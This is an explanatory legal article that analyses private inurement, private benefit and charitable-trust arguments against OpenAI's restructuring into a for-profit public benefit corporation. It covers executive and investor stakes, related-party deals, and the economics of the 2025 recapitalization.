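# Private inurement arguments against OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

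## What the law forbids: private inurement, private benefit and misuse of charitable assets

Private inurement occurs when a charity's income or assets improperly enrich its insiders. Congress first forbade it in 1909, and a charity that allows it can lose its exemption from federal income tax. The rule rarely attracts notice outside tax practice, but it did with OpenAI, which began as a charity and grew into one of the world's most valuable businesses. In 2024 and 2025, Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI, while nonprofits, former employees and watchdog groups petitioned state officials. They all complained that insiders and investors had grown rich on assets that belonged to a charity.

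That complaint combines three bodies of law. Federal tax law bans private inurement outright and limits private benefit, which is any advantage a charity gives to a private party, insider or not. State law requires that charitable assets stay in charitable use. The three differ in whom they cover, what a critic would have to prove and who can enforce them, so an allegation that fails under one may be valid under another.

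### OpenAI's structure, 2015 to 2025

The allegations follow a series of changes in who owned and controlled OpenAI's work:

- December 2015: the founders, including Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, incorporated OpenAI, Inc. (the OpenAI nonprofit) as a charity in Delaware.
- March 2019: OpenAI moved its staff and most of its work into a new for-profit business under the nonprofit's control. This was the capped-profit company, so called because investors' and employees' returns had an upper limit.
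- December 2024: OpenAI proposed to hand the business to a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have lost control.
- May 2025: OpenAI reversed course and said that the nonprofit would stay in control.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI closed its recapitalization, exchanging the old capped and residual interests for ordinary shares in OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

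OpenAI's founders banned inurement in the nonprofit's 2015 certificate of incorporation, which says that no part of its income or assets "shall ever inure to the benefit of any director, officer or member thereof", or of any private person. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations sent to California's attorney general, quotes this clause. The ban covers outside investors, who are private persons too, but presumably doesn't forbid every payment to them. A charity that buys services at a fair price receives equal value in return, and the tax rules work on the same assumption.

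### Private inurement

Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts charities on condition that "no part of the net earnings" inures to a private shareholder or individual. Benjamin Leff, a scholar of nonprofit law who analysed Musk's first lawsuit in 2024, breaks private inurement into two elements: a person in a position to influence the charity, and an excessive benefit to that person.

Both elements are broad. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) explains, courts and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) do not limit "net earnings" to accounting profit. A hospital that sold its premises to board members for much less than market value had committed inurement, although it had not paid out any earnings. Whether someone is an insider likewise depends on their actual control or influence rather than their job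 title.

A deal with an insider can involve private inurement even if the charity did well out of it. According to the IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025), which is guidance without legal force, the question is whether those in control protected the charity's interests at every stage and dealt with related parties at arm's length. On that view, the OpenAI nonprofit's very valuable stake would not by itself rebut a claim of inurement.

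Any amount of inurement is grounds for revoking a charity's tax exemption, but revocation penalizes the charity and leaves the insider's gain in place. Congress therefore added section 4958 in 1996, which taxes the insider directly. It applies to an excess benefit transaction, in which a disqualified person receives more from the charity than the value of what they give in return. A disqualified person is an insider able to exercise substantial influence over the charity. The regulations automatically include voting directors and chief executives. The US Code's *Taxes on excess benefit transactions* (2018) adds close relatives, companies in which insiders hold more than 35% of the votes, and anyone who had substantial influence within the five years before the transaction.

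An ordinary engineer would usually fall outside that definition, so the same grant of shares could be inurement if it went to the chief executive but at most private benefit if it went to the engineer.

Suppose that a charity pays its chief executive $10 million for services worth $4 million. The rates in the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions* pages give these results:

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
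|---|---|---|
| Excess benefit | $10 million − $4 million | $6 million |
| First tax on the executive | 25% of $6 million | $1.5 million |
| Repayment to the charity | Excess plus interest | $6 million plus interest |
| Second tax, if the executive does not repay in time | 200% of $6 million | $12 million |
| Tax on managers who knowingly took part | 10% of $6 million is $600,000, but a cap applies | $20,000 |

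If an executive is paid $10 million for work worth $4 million and repays the excess in time, they give up $7.5 million plus interest and keep less than $2.5 million. If they refuse to repay, they owe $13.5 million in tax. They have until the IRS sends a formal notice of deficiency or assesses the tax, and the agency can still cancel the 200% tax if they repay within another 90 days.

The tax on managers is weak by comparison. It is capped at $20,000 per transaction, and all the directors who knowingly approved the transaction share that liability. An excess benefit of $200,000 is enough to reach the cap, so directors who knowingly approved an excess of $1 billion would owe the same $20,000 between them.

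The IRS notes that the excess benefit calculation under section 4958 includes benefits from every entity that the charity controls. This matters for OpenAI because shares in a for-profit subsidiary count even if the nonprofit itself pays the insider nothing. The section covers public charities and some other exempt organizations, such as social welfare groups, but not private foundations, which typically draw their money from a few sources. Private foundations fall under section 4941, a stricter regime that taxes most dealings with insiders even at a fair price. The OpenAI nonprofit has filed Form 990, the return that public charities use, so section 4958 is the relevant section for its past dealings.

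Almost everything then turns on valuation, and here a careful board has a good deal of protection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the IRS must presume that an insider's pay is reasonable, or that a transfer of property is at fair market value, if the charity meets three conditions:

1. A board or committee whose members have no conflict of interest approves the deal in advance.
2. Those members obtain and rely on appropriate data about comparable deals.
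3. They record the reasons for their decision at the time.

The conflict-of-interest test excludes the insider and the insider's family, anyone who works under the insider's direction, anyone with a material financial interest in the deal, and directors who approve each other's benefits.

An example in the regulation shows what counts as appropriate data. A university's trustees set their president's pay at $600,000 after reading a national survey that shows a range of $100,000 to $700,000. (The regulation uses notional units, which are converted here to thousands of dollars.) The presumption does not arise, because the survey does not separate large universities from small ones. A survey showing a range of $200,000 to $300,000 at comparable institutions in the same area would support a salary of $275,000. For property, the data could be independent appraisals or competing bids.

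The comparison may include taxable companies, which greatly helps a charity that competes with technology firms for staff, since it can measure its pay against theirs. The IRS can rebut the presumption with evidence that undermines the comparable data. If the size of a payment is uncertain, the presumption generally arises only once the board has set the amount or a fixed formula. A board that skips the procedure does not break the law by doing so, but it loses the presumption, and the parties must argue about value without it. The IRS does not always win that argument. In *Caracci v. Commissioner* (2006), a federal appeals court accepted the taxpayers' own valuation and found no excess benefit.

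### Private benefit and the control test

The limit on private benefit comes from a different phrase in section 501(c)(3), the requirement that a charity be "organized and operated exclusively" for exempt purposes. It applies to benefits for anyone, including outsiders with no influence over the charity. It is less strict than the ban on inurement, because it allows private benefit that is incidental to the charitable purpose.

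A private benefit counts as incidental only if it is incidental in both kind and amount. In kind, it must be a by-product that the charity could not avoid while serving the public. The IRS gives the example of an organization that preserves a public lake, which inevitably helps the people who own houses on the shore. In amount, the benefit must be insubstantial next to the public good. Treasury's regulation on exempt purposes, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), includes the example of a museum that shows the work of promising unknown artists and gives them 90% of the price of each piece sold. The museum promotes the arts but fails this test because the artists' gain is too large a part of what it does.

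*American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner*, which the U.S. Tax Court decided in 1989, is the leading case on private benefit. The academy trained people to work on political campaigns, and education is a charitable purpose. The court treated inurement and private benefit as separate questions, so an organization with no inurement could still fail on private benefit. The academy lost its claim to exemption because its graduates went to work for the candidates of one party, which made the benefit to that party concentrated and more than incidental.

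Paying a fair price does not guarantee that a charity satisfies this rule. In another of the regulation's examples, a teaching charity licenses its only course from a company that its president owns. The company sets the tuition fees and takes any new course materials if the licence ends. The charity fails "regardless of whether the royalty payments" are reasonable, because its whole operation serves the company. Judging a commercial partnership under this rule therefore involves examining the terms of control as well as the money.

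The main test for a nonprofit's joint venture with a business is now who controls it. The test grew out of 1990s deals between nonprofit hospitals and commercial chains. The IRS presumes that the venture serves charitable ends if the nonprofit controls it, and presumes the opposite if the business partner does. In *Redlands Surgical Services* (1999), the Tax Court refused exemption to a nonprofit partner in a surgery center because it had ceded effective control to for-profit interests, and an appeals court affirmed in 2001.

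In *St. David's Health Care System v. United States*, a closer case, a charitable hospital system in Texas had put substantially all its activities into a partnership with HCA, a for-profit chain. HCA held 54.1% and managed the business, while St. David's held 45.9% and could remove the partnership's chief executive, according to Mondaq's *Federal jury issues taxpayer favored ruling in whole hospital joint venture*. The IRS revoked the exemption in 2000 on the ground that St. David's had given up control by splitting the votes equally, according to Mondaq's *Court decision and IRS revenue ruling provide additional support*. A trial judge ruled for the hospital without a trial, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the case back in 2003. As Elizabeth Magin explains in *Healthcare nonprofit's effective control over partnership will determine exempt status*, the trial court had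 to determine who held formal or effective control. In March 2004 a jury found for St. David's. The control test is evidently demanding, but a charity with less than half the equity can pass it.

OpenAI's 2019 structure seems designed to pass this test comfortably. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) explain in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that the nonprofit owned and controlled a small company, which was the general partner of the main for-profit partnership and managed a subsidiary in which Microsoft held a minority stake. Investors in the partnership agreed in writing that the nonprofit's board would govern it and that it would operate in line with the nonprofit's charitable purposes. Even the *Petition for Attorney General Action* concedes that the arrangement was "technically acceptable".

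In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him within days under pressure from Microsoft and the staff. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Leff reads the dismissal as the clearest evidence that the board was in charge, since it acted against the obvious wishes of its largest investor, but he allows that the reversal raises a doubt about whether formal independence is enough. The petitioners consider only the reversal. If the standard is "effective" control, as in St. David's, the nonprofit's formal structure alone does not refute their reading.

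Leff mainly aims to distinguish the two federal rules, private inurement and private benefit. Altman is a disqualified person because he is chief executive and a director, so an excessive return to him would be inurement. In Leff's view, Microsoft is not a disqualified person because it does not formally control the venture, so its profits "cannot be inurement", however large they are. They could only be private benefit. The IRS has no tax to levy on the recipient of a private benefit, so it must threaten the charity's exemption instead. Leff thinks this difference is deliberate and right, since the law is strict where decision-makers stand to gain and otherwise defers to independent directors.

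His conclusion about Microsoft is probably correct, though the statutory test is broader than formal control and covers anyone with substantial influence over the charity, judged on all the facts. The nearest precedent, *United Cancer Council v. Commissioner* (1999), supports it. An appeals court held in that case that a contract, even one unfavourable to the charity, did not make the other party an insider. To bring Microsoft within the inurement rule, a critic would need evidence that it could steer the nonprofit's own decisions, not just that it drove a hard bargain.

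### Charitable trust and self-dealing under state law

Only the IRS can enforce the federal rules against private inurement and private benefit. Donors cannot sue under them, so Musk's legal claims about the charity had to rest on state law. Commentary on the case can obscure this. In the University of Maryland's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Puts Nonprofit Law in Spotlight* (2026), for instance, the accountant Samuel Handwerger puts inurement and private benefit at the center of the dispute. Both concepts describe Musk's grievance, but neither gave him a legal claim.

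The main state claim is breach of charitable trust, which alleges that someone used assets given for a charitable purpose for something else. It does not require an insider or an excessive payment. California courts treat everything a charitable corporation owns as subject to such a trust, including assets it built up itself, so the petitioners count OpenAI's early research and its team, as well as the donations, among the protected assets. Delaware law is broadly similar. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz write that its courts consider a charity's general assets to be devoted to that charity's purposes.

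The petitioners and Leff disagree about how specific those purposes are. The 2015 certificate said that the nonprofit would seek to open source its technology "when applicable", and OpenAI later removed the commitment. The petitioners argue that OpenAI unlawfully diverted assets it already held by using them under the new wording. Leff replies that donors who wanted open source as a binding condition should have written one. "When applicable" seems to leave the choice to the directors, which makes this a weaker example of diversion than a transfer of assets for too little money.

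A charity may sell its assets to a business, but the charitable sector must receive fair market value. Beaty (2024) reports in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* that some experts would apply this rule to assets moving into OpenAI's for-profit subsidiaries, and would also want payment for any control the nonprofit gave up. California enforced the rule on a large scale in the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers converted to for-profit companies and state regulators demanded that independent foundations be funded with the full value of the charitable assets.

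California's self-dealing rule, section 5233 of the Corporations Code, covers deals in which a charity's director has a material financial interest. Such a deal generally needs approval from the attorney general, a court or the disinterested directors, and the directors must find that it is fair and that the charity could not reasonably have got better terms. Delaware is more permissive. Under section 144 of its General Corporation Law, a deal with an interested director can stand if informed, disinterested directors approve it in good faith, or if it is fair to the corporation.

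Because the OpenAI nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, Delaware law governs its internal affairs. But the *Petition for Attorney General Action* argues that California law should govern the charitable trust, since the nonprofit has always had its headquarters and built up its assets there. The attorneys general of both states supervise charities on the public's behalf. California's attorney general can demand documents, question witnesses under oath and go to court. Andrew Steinberg, a nonprofit lawyer whom Beaty interviewed, expected regulators to look mainly at how directors reached a decision, and often to defer to them if none stood to gain from it.

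## The claim that OpenAI's leaders and staff enriched themselves

Musk accused Altman of "rampant self-dealing" in his original *Complaint* (2024), filed in August, and repeated the phrase in his *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024), filed in November. Neither document has a count for private inurement. The August complaint had fifteen counts, none of them for self-dealing or breach of charitable trust. The November complaint had 26 and added both, basing the self-dealing count on section 5233 of California's Corporations Code. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in May, again starts with contract, unjust enrichment and fraud. The wording makes sense because a donor cannot sue under the federal ban on inurement, but the ban is still a good test of what he alleged.

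### Benefits that come through a subsidiary

Nearly every benefit in dispute came from OpenAI's for-profit companies, because they employ the staff and hold the contracts. The nonprofit had one employee and spent $7.8 million in 2024. It paid Altman no salary, but related companies paid him $65,638.

A charity cannot escape the inurement rule by routing a payment through a company it controls, but the regulation under section 4958 defines control as owning more than half of a corporation's stock, by vote or value, or more than half of the profits or capital interests in a partnership. Running the business may not be enough. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, the nonprofit held a capped stake in the capped-profit company plus a right to any profit left above everyone's caps. Whether that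 came to more than half depends on how one values a right to profits that might never arrive. The recapitalization raised the question again, since the OpenAI Foundation appoints the PBC's directors but holds well under half of its shares. If the nonprofit's interest didn't meet the definition, the IRS could still rely on the general ban in section 501(c)(3), which applies based on the substance of an arrangement.

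Altman signed the OpenAI nonprofit's tax returns under penalty of perjury. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for both 2023 and 2024, the nonprofit answered "No" when asked whether it had engaged in an excess benefit transaction. It also answered "No" when asked about business deals with its directors, officers or founders, or with companies in which they held more than 35%.

These answers don't settle much. The first is a legal conclusion signed by the person whose dealings are in dispute. The second covers only the nonprofit's own contracts, so it could be true even if insiders made deals with the for-profit companies.

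### Altman's outside investments

At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest were $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-aging drugs.

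Altman is plainly an insider, so the open question is whether OpenAI gave any of these companies more than it got back. Most of the public evidence concerns Helion and Reddit:

| Fact needed | Helion agreement, 2024 | Reddit agreement, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | OpenAI has not bought any power yet; terms for future purchases are not public | $200 million |
| Comparable deals | Microsoft's agreement to buy Helion's power from 2028 | Google's licence for Reddit's data, also from 2024 |
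| Who approved it | Not public | OpenAI's board approved the final terms, according to Altman |
| Altman's part | Suggested working with Helion in late 2022; says he recused himself from the 2024 deal and did not sign it | Took part in the talks |

Altman testified that his recusals from Helion business covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. That is close to what the presumption of reasonableness requires. The regulation lets a conflicted insider answer the directors' questions if he leaves before they debate and vote.

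The IRS's own guidance sets a stricter standard, which is arm's-length conduct at every stage. Altman chaired Helion's board when he asked OpenAI's board to explore a deal, and he vouched for it. He also acknowledged that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power. He took part in the Reddit negotiations while he held a stake worth more than $600 million. He said that the talks grew out of mediation under threat of legal action and that the board asked him to join because he had the most context. He called this a "standard corporate recusal", though he had helped to negotiate. Even so, if unconflicted directors compared the price with similar licences and recorded their reasons, the deal would probably qualify for the presumption.

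Helion also raises a problem for the critics. Altman owns roughly a third of the company, just short of the 35% threshold that would make Helion itself a disqualified person. Other insiders' shares could push the total over that threshold, and Brockman holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed, so the exact shareholdings could matter.

A later proposal is more troubling. In a letter of 8 May 2026 asking Altman for documents, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited press reports that he had proposed an OpenAI investment of about $500 million in Helion, at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. Investors had previously valued the company, which has no revenue, at $5.4 billion. At $35 billion, $500 million buys about 1.4% of Helion, a stake that would be worth about $77 million at the earlier valuation. If the lower valuation was right, OpenAI would have overpaid by more than $400 million,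 and Altman's own stake would have risen on paper to more than $10 billion. If Helion had made enough progress to justify $35 billion, OpenAI would have paid a fair price. An independent appraisal or an outside investor paying the same price would help show which valuation was right. However, the committee described only a proposal, which would not confer an excess benefit unless OpenAI carried it out.

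The largest deal on the list by dollar value is with the chip maker Cerebras, for $10 billion of computing. It is a weak example of inurement because Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth $3.2 million. Even if the contract had doubled the company's value, he would have gained about $3.2 million, which is very little compared with his other holdings.

Directors can only manage conflicts they know about. The reports the committee quoted suggest that the board that dismissed Altman in 2023 knew little about his investments. The board that took over after his return set up an audit committee to review conflicts, but OpenAI did not disclose the details. The Helion and Reddit agreements both came after the board changed, so the audit committee's minutes would probably be the best evidence for either side.

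### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Musk also sued the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, along with its management company and several related entities formed between 2021 and 2024. Altman formally owned the fund until OpenAI changed the arrangement in 2024. OpenAI has said he had no financial interest in it.

It is odd for Altman, as chief executive, to hold legal title to a fund that carries OpenAI's name, but title does not benefit him if the money goes to others. The fund's partnership agreement should settle this, since it sets out who receives the manager's fees and share of the profits. A clause giving either to Altman would be real evidence of inurement, unless he had earned it at a fair rate. Without such a clause, critics can point only to his influence over which start-ups received money, which is hard to value in money terms.

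### Altman's missing equity

In his first complaint, Musk alleged that Altman and Microsoft held "significant interests" in the OpenAI companies. By November 2024, he had extended the allegation to Brockman. He turned out to be right about Brockman, but Altman still had no direct equity in May 2026, according to Reuters.

Altman did come close to getting equity. In September 2024, when OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $150 billion, he and the chief financial officer told staff that investors were concerned about his lack of a stake, Fortune (2024) reported. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, said the directors had discussed equity for Altman but had not discussed specific numbers or made a decision. In another article, Fortune (2024) quoted the pay consultant Jody Thelander, who thought a 7% stake would be in line with what people in similar positions receive.

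At that valuation, a 7% stake would have been worth $10.5 billion. Granting it might still have been lawful, since a consultant's survey of chief executives' stakes is the kind of data a careful board would gather. But it would have been hard to show that the survey covered comparable posts, because few other chief executives run a business of this size under a charity.

The grant didn't happen, so the inurement rule has nothing to apply to. A stock-market listing would make more detail public, because the prospectus would have to describe OpenAI's deals with related parties and list executives' shareholdings. OpenAI filed for a listing confidentially in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expects the filing to bring closer scrutiny of the related-party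 deals.

### Brockman's $30 billion stake

Brockman told the court that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Molo asked why Brockman had not donated most of it to the nonprofit. He also questioned him about a 2017 journal entry that read, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

The entry is embarrassing, but motive is not an element of inurement, and an insider who wants to be rich may still be paid fairly. Brockman was clearly an insider, since he sat on the nonprofit's board until November 2023 and the law looks back five years. The argument is about whether he received more than fair value.

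Under the regulation, property is valued when the charity hands it over, and whether a fixed payment for services was reasonable depends on the facts at the time of the agreement. Suppose that Brockman's interest was worth $50 million when he received it, and that his work was worth as much. He received no excess benefit, even if the interest later grew 600-fold to $30 billion. Suppose instead that the interest was worth $500 million when he received it, his work was still worth $50 million, and the board had accepted an appraisal of $50 million for the interest. The excess benefit would be $450 million, even if OpenAI had gone bankrupt the following year.

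To prove inurement, a critic would need the date of each grant, the appraisal behind it, the stakes of founders in similar positions and the names of those who approved it. The current value of the stake does little to establish any of these. The 2024 tax return offers only limited evidence. In it, OpenAI reported that independent people had reviewed the chief executive's pay against comparable data, but it answered "No" to the same question about other officers and key employees. That answer concerns the nonprofit's own officers, and Brockman was no longer one by then.

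The recapitalization may give critics a stronger argument. Brockman's interest in the capped-profit company was presumably capped, like other employees' interests. Exchanging it for ordinary shares was a new transaction, which would be assessed at October 2025 values. If the new shares were worth more than the old interest, the difference could itself be an excess benefit. The charity was giving up its own right to profits above the caps at the same time.

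In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026), Musk's lawyers argued that equity should have been "entirely off limits" to Altman and Brockman, and asked for the two men's gains to go to the charity. Federal tax law is less strict. It allows a charity to pay insiders what their work is worth, and it doesn't rule out paying them in shares.

OpenAI's answer at trial had little to do with valuation either. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers produced old messages to show that Musk had initially supported a for-profit company. Those messages are relevant to whether Altman and Brockman deceived him, but they are no defence to inurement, because a donor has no power to approve it.

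### Employees' equity

Fore (2026) reports in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that OpenAI has about 4,000 employees and pays them an average of $1.5 million in stock. If the average covers all of them, the total is about $6 billion.

The petitioners who wrote to California's attorney general in April 2025 treated employees' gains as a diversion of charitable assets. In its May reply, OpenAI argued that a share in its success is "necessary to attract and retain the top talent" that its mission requires, and that rivals had offered "lucrative packages" to the same people. It also denied that private benefits for employees and investors amounted to inurement.

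That denial is correct for most of the staff, since they are not insiders. The petitioners suggested that employees had used their influence once, in November 2023, by backing Altman's return to protect their financial stakes. OpenAI replied that there was "zero support for that outrageous claim". Even if the petitioners are right about the motive, the tax code's test of influence applies to each person individually, and joining a mass protest probably doesn't make an employee an insider.

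That leaves private benefit, where OpenAI's recruitment argument is strong on one half of the test. A charity that wants to build advanced AI has to hire people whom Google and Meta also want, so well-paid staff are a by-product it can hardly avoid. The amount is harder to defend. Fore describes the average as the highest of any tech start-up in history, though the fairer comparison is with the large companies that bid for the same researchers. OpenAI would also have to show that $6 billion is modest next to the public good it does, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

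Employees have also sold shares. When an outside investor buys them, the sale costs the charity nothing directly. The legal question is then about the original grant of shares, not the sale, unless OpenAI itself bought the shares or subsidized the price.

OpenAI's letter compares its structure with that of Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company behind the Firefox browser. The comparison supports the point that a charity may own a business, but it does little to justify equity for executives or investors, because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company. The letter defends benefits to employees and investors as groups but doesn't separately defend what directors and officers received, even though the strict rule applies to them.

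### Directors' business ties

In July 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained to the IRS about business ties between OpenAI and its directors. OpenAI publicly lists some of the directors' outside posts as qualifications. Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Adebayo Ogunlesi heads Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm.

A director is always an insider, so a complaint of this kind depends on whether the director received a benefit. An outside post alone isn't a benefit, and a director's company gets nothing extra if it buys access to OpenAI's models at the price every customer pays. A critic would need to identify a contract and show that the director has a stake in the other company and that the terms were better than a stranger could get. Such a contract would normally be with one of OpenAI's for-profit companies, so the nonprofit's answer of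 "No" about insider deals would not rule it out.

OpenAI could also lose the presumption of reasonableness if even one director who approves someone else's pay has an undisclosed interest. In its 2024 return, OpenAI counted eight of its nine voting directors as independent and reported no business relationships among its directors and officers. It also reported a written conflict-of-interest policy with annual disclosure.

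The same return shows that related companies paid several of these directors $140,000 each for about five hours' work a week, or roughly $540 an hour. These payments benefit insiders through a subsidiary, and whether they are excessive depends on what similar boards pay. Fidji Simo received $127,500 as a director in 2024 and left the board in 2025 to become OpenAI's chief executive of applications. Under the five-year rule, her executive pay also has to meet the insider standard.

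No IRS response to the Midas Project's complaint is publicly known. Federal law generally bars the agency from telling a complainant whether it has opened an examination, so the lack of a known response does not indicate whether the complaint has merit.

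## The claim that Microsoft and other investors gained at the charity's expense

Outside investors gained far more from OpenAI than its executives did. Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, more than four times what Brockman later said his own was worth. Microsoft is probably not an insider, so critics have to show that it received more than an incidental private benefit, or that the nonprofit gave up charitable assets for too little.

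Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that a museum may open a gift shop, but that the shop "can't loot the museum", The Next Web reported. OpenAI's reply is that the nonprofit got fair terms. The dispute covers three transactions:

| Transaction | What the nonprofit gave up | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to the capped-profit company, 2019 | Staff, research and computing resources | A capped stake, the right to all profits above everyone's caps, and control of the company |
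| Microsoft's $10 billion investment, 2023 | Reportedly, most of the company's profits until Microsoft reached its cap | No money directly, but $10 billion for the company it controlled |
| Recapitalization, 2025 | Its capped stake and its right to profits above the caps | About 26% of the ordinary shares, a warrant for more, and the power to appoint and remove directors |

### The 2019 transfer

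Donors gave the OpenAI nonprofit $130.5 million, according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. By March 2019, the nonprofit had built GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. It then moved most of its operations into the capped-profit company.

In its letter of 15 May 2025 to California's attorney general, OpenAI said that the nonprofit received a capped stake equal to the fair market value of what it transferred. The board had commissioned an independent valuation to set the amount. Such a valuation is the right kind of evidence, but OpenAI's lawyers did not give the figure, the method or the valuer's name. The valuer could have honestly reached a low figure, because GPT-2 was still a research project.

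The nonprofit's right to profits above the caps gave it some protection against a valuation that was too low. If the business had then grown enormously, the surplus would eventually have gone to the nonprofit.

First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* called this cap "preposterously high" and said that the nonprofit would get nothing until investors had made their hundredfold return. The petition seems to overlook the nonprofit's own capped stake, which would presumably have paid out alongside the investors'. Musk similarly said at trial that if a cap is "super high", OpenAI is "really a for-profit at that point", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

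The petitioners also argued that OpenAI should have reported the transfer to California's attorney general. OpenAI replied that it had, but the report it cited is dated November 2020, 20 months after the transfer. Late notice might breach procedure, but it would not show that the price was too low.

### Microsoft's $10 billion investment

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. The full terms are not public, so the petitioners relied on press reports. According to those reports, Microsoft would receive 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion. It would then receive 49%, and the nonprofit 2%, until Microsoft reached a cap of about $92 billion.

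If these figures are right and the cap covers everything Microsoft receives, OpenAI would have to make about $17 billion in profit for Microsoft to recover its money, and about $161 billion more for Microsoft to reach the cap. The nonprofit would have received about $3.2 billion by then. That is very little for the charity that controlled the company, but the 2% share was temporary. Once all the investors had reached their caps, all further profit would have belonged to the nonprofit.

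The petitioners also said that the arrangement protected investors from risk and left the nonprofit to bear it. This claim is hard to accept because Microsoft had put in $13 billion and would have lost it if the company failed. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024, and it had warned investors that it might never make a profit.

Whether Microsoft's benefit was incidental depends partly on whether OpenAI needed the money for its charitable purpose, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It told the attorney general that GPT-3 took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, and that donations could never have covered such costs. But Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified at trial that the computing power was needed for commercial products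 but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", Piedmont Exedra reported.

OpenAI has the stronger argument if its mission includes building AGI itself. *Not for Private Gain* accepts that building AGI was one way of pursuing the mission but insists that it was never the mission.

The petitioners' most useful precedent is *Est of Hawaii* (1979), in which the Tax Court ruled against a nonprofit that was "simply the instrument to subsidize the for-profit corporations" around it. OpenAI's formal structure was different because the nonprofit controlled the company in which Microsoft invested. OpenAI also said it had negotiated every arrangement with Microsoft at arm's length.

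### The 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI abolished the profit caps in October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) valued the nonprofit's new shares at about $130 billion and announced that the nonprofit would receive more if the company reached a valuation milestone. The nonprofit held 26%, according to *OpenAI completes its for-profit recapitalization*. Microsoft held 27%, which left about 47% for employees and other investors.

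In a hypothetical example, an investor puts $1 billion into a company that a charity controls, with returns capped at 100 times the investment. The investor is entitled to the first $100 billion the company pays out, and the charity is entitled to everything after that. They then swap these rights for ordinary shares, which have no cap on returns, with 26% going to the charity and 74% to the investor.

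| Total the company pays out | Charity's amount with the cap | Charity's amount with 26% of the shares | Effect on the charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion | Gains $13 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion | About even |
| $500 billion | $400 billion | $130 billion | Loses $270 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $900 billion | $260 billion | Loses $640 billion |

Investors gain whatever the charity loses in the swap. The swap could still be fair, because the charity gives up a chance at a very large payout for shares that pay out even if the company does only moderately well. Suppose the charity trades a right to everything the company pays out above $100 billion for 26% of the shares, and the company has a 90% chance of paying out $50 billion and a 10% chance of paying out $1,000 billion. The old right is worth $90 billion on average and the shares about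 $38 billion, so the charity would need 62% of the company to break even. If the larger payout is $200 billion instead, the old right is worth $10 billion and the shares about $17 billion, so the charity gains from the swap.

The real exchange was more complicated, because investors had different caps and the nonprofit's warrant restores some of the upside. Whether the exchange was fair also depends on how likely very large profits were. In 2019, OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. On that forecast, the right to profits above the caps was probably the nonprofit's most valuable asset.

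By May 2025, OpenAI was saying that the caps on investors' profits had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition does make enormous profits less likely, which would reduce the value of the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps. But OpenAI was negotiating with investors who wanted the caps removed, and there is no public estimate of what that right was worth when the nonprofit gave it up.

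The petitioners suggested that a hundredfold cap on investors' returns "might be entirely theoretical". If so, removing it cost the nonprofit little. Their objections to both the height of the cap and its removal are consistent only if OpenAI's prospects improved greatly in between. That is a reasonable position, since the company was reportedly valued at $300 billion by early 2025.

The critics have a stronger case on Microsoft, based on the reported figures. The old terms capped the profits it could receive from OpenAI at $92 billion, about seven times its investment. Its new shares were worth $135 billion on the first day. If the reported cap was accurate and complete, Microsoft's financial interest grew by at least $43 billion, and by more after allowing for the delay and risk in collecting capped profits.

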